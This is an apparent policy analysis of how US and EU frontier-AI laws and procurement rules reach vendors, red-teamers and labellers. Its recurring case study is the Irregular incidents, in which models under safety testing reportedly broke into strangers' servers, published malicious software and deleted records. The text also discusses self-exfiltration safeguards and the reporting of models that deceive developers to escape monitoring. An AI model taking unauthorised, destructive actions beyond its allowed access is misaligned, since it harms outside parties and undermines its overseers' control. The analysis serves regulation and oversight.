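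A firm that accepts the whole clause still takes on duties that mostly concern data. Published accounts of the final text describe no requirement to isolate test computers or protect workers from disturbing material. The clause's one provision on safeguards gives the contractor seven days to tell the government after identifying a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails. This notice helps an agency that uses the model, but not a third party whose server a model attacked during testing.

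### From deviation to regulation

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulations for a whole category of contracts. An earlier memo in the same regulatory overhaul, GSA (2026), tells purchasing staff to follow a deviation's text instead of the regulation it replaces. The clause therefore already binds companies that sign contracts containing it. Officials can also add it to existing contracts. GSA set 6 November as the date for adding it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts for commercial products.

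Formal rulemaking is to follow, with another round of public comment. As of early October, GSA had given no dates for it. Until the rulemaking is complete, GSA can rescind the clause without going through that process. A company that signs a long subcontract now should provide for changes to the clause's wording.

The comment period will also be a chance to bring safety testing into the clause. GSA would need to add evaluation to the list of tasks and create a second trigger, such as access to a model without its usual safeguards, because most testers would not meet the data condition.

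## What frontier AI laws in Europe and three US states ask of vendors

GSA's clause applies to firms that handle government data, so it doesn't cover most companies that test or attack models. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate powerful models regardless of who buys them, and place nearly all their duties on developers. California's AB 316 affects lawsuits against both developers and vendors, but creates no new duties.

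| Law | Applies from | Whom it mainly binds | What it means for vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers | Duties reach them only through contracts |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Companies that sell these systems | They must sign written agreements |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
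| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers | The same |
| SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large developers | The same, plus audits that touch on contractors |
| AB 316 | January 2026 | Anyone sued over harm from AI they developed, modified or used | They lose one defence |

### Written agreements under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system or model is the company that puts it on the market. The Act's most detailed rules concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Act Service Desk's version of *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

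This is the Act's clearest duty for vendors. It covers input suppliers as well as the companies that operate high-risk systems, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The Act's introduction, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, mentions suppliers of model training, retraining, testing and evaluation, so the duty is clearly meant to include fine-tuning and testing firms.

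Suppose a German company sells hiring software and pays a Kenyan vendor to rate the software's answers. Their agreement might require the vendor to hand over its labelling guidelines and records of how it checked the ratings. The agreement would not have to limit how much disturbing text a worker reads, because Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act covers only what the German company needs for its own compliance.

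The article also has no flow-down clause. If the Kenyan vendor gets its workers from a staffing firm, the text leaves unclear whether that firm counts as another third party that supplies a service. If it does, the German company would need an agreement with a firm it may never have heard of. Otherwise, the duty stops at the vendor.

An amendment to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave companies more time to prepare for the high-risk rules, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The Council of the EU says these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendment also added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools remain exempt, except those that publish general-purpose models.

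The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, which could include a flow-down clause and a confidentiality exception for safety reports. If it did, small vendors would have official wording to propose.

When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk system, Article 25 now also requires the original provider to tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty would have been useful to Irregular if it had applied to testing, but the article doesn't require developers to give testers the same information about unreleased models, even though a tester may be the first outsider to use a model without its safeguards.

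### Rules that affect outsourced staff and red-teamers

The amendment also changed the duty to train staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate these systems on their behalf. Those others can include a contractor's employees. Companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as the old rule required, so a short online course might be enough.

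The amendment's ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images made without consent affects red-teamers more directly. It applies to organisations that use an AI system to produce such material, as well as to companies that sell systems for it. A vendor that tests an image generator's filters by trying to make it produce abuse images could therefore break the law itself.

The introduction to the amendment says that the ban on child abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming and evaluation where national law provides a defence. A developer's permission is therefore not enough, and the vendor has to check the criminal law wherever its testers work, because a defence available in one country may not exist in another. The passage does not mention intimate images of adults.

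### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become a provider itself, with its own duties under the Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which PYMNTS quotes, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or large-scale risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

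Freshfields explains that if the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, for a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

Data vendors will hardly ever reach this level. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow companies to estimate computing power as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. By this estimate, fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The threshold for the most capable models is nearly two million times that amount.

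Six thousand examples were also enough to make GPT-4o recommend harmful things in the insecure-code experiment. The threshold is a reasonable way to find companies that have in effect built a new model, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is.

A vendor working for the developer is exempt in any case. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the guidelines treat fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Surge retrained all of Claude under contract to Anthropic, Anthropic would still be the only provider. This keeps responsibility with a company that regulators can find, but the developer must also answer legally for a vendor's mistakes.

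### What general-purpose developers owe

The EU AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. These providers must keep technical documentation that covers how they obtained and selected their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The July 2026 amendment did not postpone these duties.

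None of these requirements mentions vendors, but a developer that buys its training data and testing cannot document them without the vendors' help, so it needs a contract that entitles it to their records. If a subcontractor did the work, the vendor needs the same right to the subcontractor's records. The Commission, which alone supervises general-purpose models, can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but it has no comparable power over, for example, a labelling office in Nairobi.

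The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused in 2025.

Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Evaluators should get enough access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also get enough time, and the code indicates that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Irregular's typical turnaround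 is 48 to 72 hours.

The code therefore encourages developers to give outsiders the kind of model that caused the trouble at Irregular, and some of its security measures address the resulting risk. Signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the parameters of an unreleased model. They must also reduce the risk that a model will copy itself elsewhere, for example by using a sandbox, and the risk of sabotage, for example by checking training data for signs of tampering.

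The background checks would not cover most red-teamers, who type questions into a model that the developer hosts and have no access to its parameters. They would matter in the Nairobi example if the subsidiary kept the model's files on its own computers. But the code binds only the developer that signed it, so the developer would have to require the checks in its contract with the vendor. The requirement would then pass through the same three lower contracts as the ban on internet access.

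### Whom the state laws regulate

The three state laws share most of their text. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law modelled on the other two, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes.

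Each law regulates "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The strictest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Mercor reportedly earns more than that, but these laws would cover it only if it trained a frontier model.

The New York and Illinois laws require large developers to file a statement with the state that identifies their owners and contacts, but not their vendors. The penalty for failing to file, $1,000 a day, is loosely drafted and applies to "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates" a large frontier model without a statement. The state agencies that impose this penalty would probably not fine a vendor that runs an unreleased model on computers in Chicago, even though the vendor does, in a sense, operate the model, because only large developers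 have to file.

### What the frameworks say about third parties

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks and protects unreleased models from theft by "internal or external parties". California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" these matters. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter, requiring it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

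None of the three laws requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator. When a developer releases a model, it must summarise how much outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to name them. Giving an unreleased model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can send a model to a testing firm months before it has to publish anything about it.

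However, developers must comply with their own frameworks, so a state could enforce a promise that a developer makes about its vendors. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that every outside tester will check isolation before each run. If a freelancer in Nairobi skips the check, the developer has broken its framework and may have to pay up to $1 million. In New York and Illinois, the penalty for a later violation can reach $3 million. The attorney general can bring the case without having a contract with anyone in the chain.

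Developers write these frameworks themselves, so they can avoid making specific promises about vendors. A careful lawyer may advise a company to write that it "works with third parties as appropriate", because that wording contains no specific promise the company could break. California could discourage this by listing the vendor controls that every framework must address, as it already does for the security of model weights.

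SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a term in GSA's clause could override it.

### The Illinois audits

From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must have an independent auditor check every year whether they comply with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but lawmakers removed that requirement. New York also dropped an audit requirement from its final law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports.

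The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior people with enough authority to make sure that the company, "its employees, and its contractors" carry out the framework. An auditor could report, for example, that a vice-president is responsible for vendors and has the power to stop a test. The wording does not clearly require the auditor to check whether any vendor follows the rules.

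The auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents, but only the developer seems to be obliged to provide them. If a vendor's subsidiary in Kenya holds the isolation logs, the auditor can see them only if the developer also has them or has a contractual right to get them. A developer that expects an auditor to ask for the logs in 2028 should include a right to them in the vendor contracts it signs in 2027.

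Illinois's law partly addresses the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditor's fee must not depend on the audit's result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. The law is also unclear on whether a firm that already earns testing fees from the developer has a "financial interest" in it. A sensible reading would exclude the developer's own testing vendors from acting as auditors, since they would be judging controls over their own work.

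The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Readers may learn that a developer's supervision of contractors has weaknesses, but not what they are or which contractors are involved.

### Whether anyone had to report the Irregular incidents

At Irregular, models broke into strangers' systems, published malicious software and deleted records. All three state laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event.

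| Event in the definition | The published facts |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury | Nobody is known to have touched the weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No deaths, and no sign of damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Anthropic described recklessness and biased reasoning, not deception of this kind |

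The last item excludes tests designed to provoke deception. That exception would not have applied here, because the tests were designed to measure hacking, though there seems to have been no deception.

On the published facts, no developer had to report to any of the three states. The definition of a reportable incident depends on how much harm results. If one of the servers had controlled hospital equipment and a patient had died, the same open connection would have led to a reportable incident. The fictional $5 million loss in the Nairobi example is 0.5 percent of the property threshold.

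Only California's law was in force in July 2026. The table shows when reports would have been due if all the rules had applied and the incidents had qualified. The deadlines run from 24 July, by which Anthropic had identified its first three incidents, and from 29 July, when Irregular told OpenAI.

| Rule | Time allowed | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days from discovery | 8 August | 13 August |
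| New York and Illinois | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 27 July | 1 August |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days from awareness of the model's involvement | 29 July | 3 August |

The state laws shorten the period to 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of them would have required anything of Irregular. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident also leaves out the time the news takes to travel up the chain, which could be nine days in the Nairobi example.

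The European position is less certain. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights law. Under the code, they also include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks. Malicious software that ran on 15 systems could well qualify, as could the break-in to a live database, particularly if it held personal data about Europeans.

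But the Act does not apply to testing a model before its release, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers Irregular's tests because they were meant to be simulations. A regulator could reply that the code covers a model's whole life, and that the duty applied once the developer had released the model and then discovered the incident. The regulator has the better argument for a model that was on sale by July, but would have a much weaker one for Anthropic's internal research model.

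No public record shows whether any developer reported to the AI Office. Reports under the state laws are confidential too, so the public might not have learned of Google's case before September even if reporting had been required. California will publish annual anonymised summaries from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. A summary could at least show that one vendor's fault had affected four developers, if the officials writing it notice the connection.

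### Protection for workers who report

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, with monthly updates on what the company has done. RAISE contains no such protection.

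The definition does not specify whose employee the person must be. An engineer employed by a testing vendor might argue that it covers them because their job is to assess these risks. But other provisions, such as the duty to post notices in the developer's workplaces, suggest that lawmakers meant the developer's own staff. Freelancers are not employees unless a court decides that the vendor has misclassified them.

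Even if the engineer succeeded, the prohibition applies only to frontier developers, so it would not cover a confidentiality agreement between a staffing firm and a tester. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, gives some protection to an employee of a Californian vendor, but probably not to a tester in Nairobi.

All three states also let members of the public report critical incidents, so the freelancer could use the public form. Officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Filing the form does not protect the freelancer from losing the work.

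The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including self-employed people and anyone who works under the direction of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. It has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A labeller in Dublin who works for a Meta contractor could rely on it, but a labeller in Kenya would struggle to do so because a European court can do little to make a Kenyan staffing firm rehire someone.

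SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm as employees. It would have barred the developer and its contractors and subcontractors from silencing them. Of all the state proposals, it came closest to solving the problem at Sama, where the workers' confidentiality agreements were with their employer and not with Meta. It would still have excluded most labellers, because they don't work on the risk of critical harm.

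### What AB 316 changes for vendors

In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, AB 316 bars defendants that developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A fine-tuning vendor modifies a model and a testing vendor uses one, so the law covers both.

If the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted sued Anthropic and Irregular in California, AB 316 would prevent either defendant from escaping liability by arguing that the model chose its target by itself. They could still dispute what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. The company would still have to prove its case, for example by showing that a careful tester would have checked the connection.

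Irregular and Anthropic could also blame each other. Irregular might point to the prompt that told Claude it had no internet access, while Anthropic might point to the open connection. AB 316 allows these arguments because it lets a defendant present evidence of another person's fault. The law makes it harder to blame the AI, but leaves a jury, or an indemnity in the companies' contract, to determine how vendor and developer divide liability.

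New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, states that nothing in it stops a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A vendor is plainly another entity, so vendors that work for New York developers can expect to be named in their clients' defence. The word "factor" might even include the model's own behaviour, though no court has interpreted it yet.

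### The EU directive on supply chains

The laws on frontier models barely cover workers who read violent text as part of their job. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive could protect them more, because it requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and among their business partners, and to prevent or end the harm they find.

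The directive uses flow-down clauses. Under one of its measures, a company seeks a contractual promise from its direct partner to follow the company's code of conduct and to obtain matching promises from the partner's own partners. A developer could therefore pass limits on exposure to disturbing material on to a staffing firm because a regulator expects it, and not only on the developer's own initiative.

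In February 2026 the EU narrowed the directive, which originally applied to European companies with more than 1,000 employees and 450 million euros in turnover. It now applies to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros in turnover, and to foreign companies with more than 1.5 billion euros in turnover inside the EU. Companies must comply from July 2029, and fines may not exceed 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

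Google and Meta easily exceed the threshold for foreign companies. OpenAI and Anthropic may or may not exceed it in 2029, depending on their European sales. Sama is much too small, but a few vendors are large enough to be covered themselves. Teleperformance, the French outsourcing company that bought Majorel in 2023, employs several hundred thousand people. It would have to examine its own moderation and labelling offices even if its clients' contracts didn't require it.

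The Commission had proposed limiting most checks to direct business partners. A developer whose vendor uses subcontractors would then have had less need to check those subcontractors, where conditions are often worst. The final version lets companies concentrate on the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, at any level of the supply chain. If several areas are equally serious, companies may start with direct partners. They must also avoid asking smaller partners for information available elsewhere.

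The most important loss for workers was the EU-wide rule on civil liability, which would have required every member state to let victims claim compensation from a company that failed in its duties. A Kenyan labeller suing in Europe would now have to rely on national law, under which the Karachi families' claim against KiK failed. The directive also no longer requires a company to drop a partner that keeps causing harm, though the company may have to suspend business with it. After what happened to Sama's employees, that is probably an improvement, provided the company uses the suspension to fix the problem.

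The directive concerns human rights and the environment. A model that breaks into a company's server fits neither category well, so the directive would not have kept Irregular's machines offline.

### Developers alone, or vendors too

According to its opening section, SB 53 regulates only developers partly because lawmakers wanted to learn about the most serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A handful of developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff, but many testing firms have only a few dozen employees. Certification costs in US defence contracting show how quickly similar rules can push small suppliers out. If small testing firms left the market, developers would have fewer independent evaluators to choose from.

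Enforcement is also simpler when one company is responsible. If the vendor and the developer both have a duty to prevent the same accident, each may rely on the other to prevent it, and each can blame the other afterwards. A developer that pays for every accident has a strong reason to choose careful vendors and write good contracts. It can also refuse to hand over the model, which state officials cannot do for it.

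This argument depends on the developer being able to find out what its vendor does, and events in 2026 cast doubt on that. Anthropic had the transcripts of Irregular's tests but overlooked the intrusions for months. Meta and Google learned about theirs from the vendor. A vendor that fears losing a client has a reason to delay telling the developer, which cannot report an incident until it knows about it.

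A vendor may also know something that none of its clients do. In late July, Irregular was probably the only company that knew the same fault had affected four developers. If the law had required it to report to a regulator within 72 hours, officials could have learned of the fault about seven weeks before the public did and asked whether other testing firms had it too. A legal duty would also have overridden any confidentiality clause in Irregular's contracts, so the company would not have had to choose between its clients' interests and the public's.

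The strongest case is therefore for giving vendors one narrow duty rather than applying all of SB 53 to them. A state could define the duty by the kind of model a vendor runs: "Anyone who runs a frontier model with reduced safeguards shall report any unauthorised access to outside systems to the developer and the state within 72 hours." This would cover Irregular but not a freelancer who rates poems. A small firm would have to make a phone call and fill in a web form instead of obtaining a certificate.

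Such a rule would also have to drop the requirement of death or a billion dollars in damage, or nobody would report under it. That would produce more reports, some trivial. In the AI Security Institute's test with internet access, 10 of the 122 runs in a single series went wrong. A regulator with a small staff would need a short form for minor events and permission to group similar ones, but it would learn about failures while they were still easy to fix.

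A direct duty on vendors is harder to enforce abroad. California could fine a vendor in San Francisco, but it would have trouble collecting from a subsidiary in Nairobi, because American judgments cannot be registered in Kenya. Kenya could pass its own rule, though its parliament has recently focused more on attracting outsourcing work than on regulating it. To reach offshore vendors, California would have to act through the developer. For example, it could forbid the developer to give a model without safeguards to any firm that has not agreed in writing to report directly to the state.
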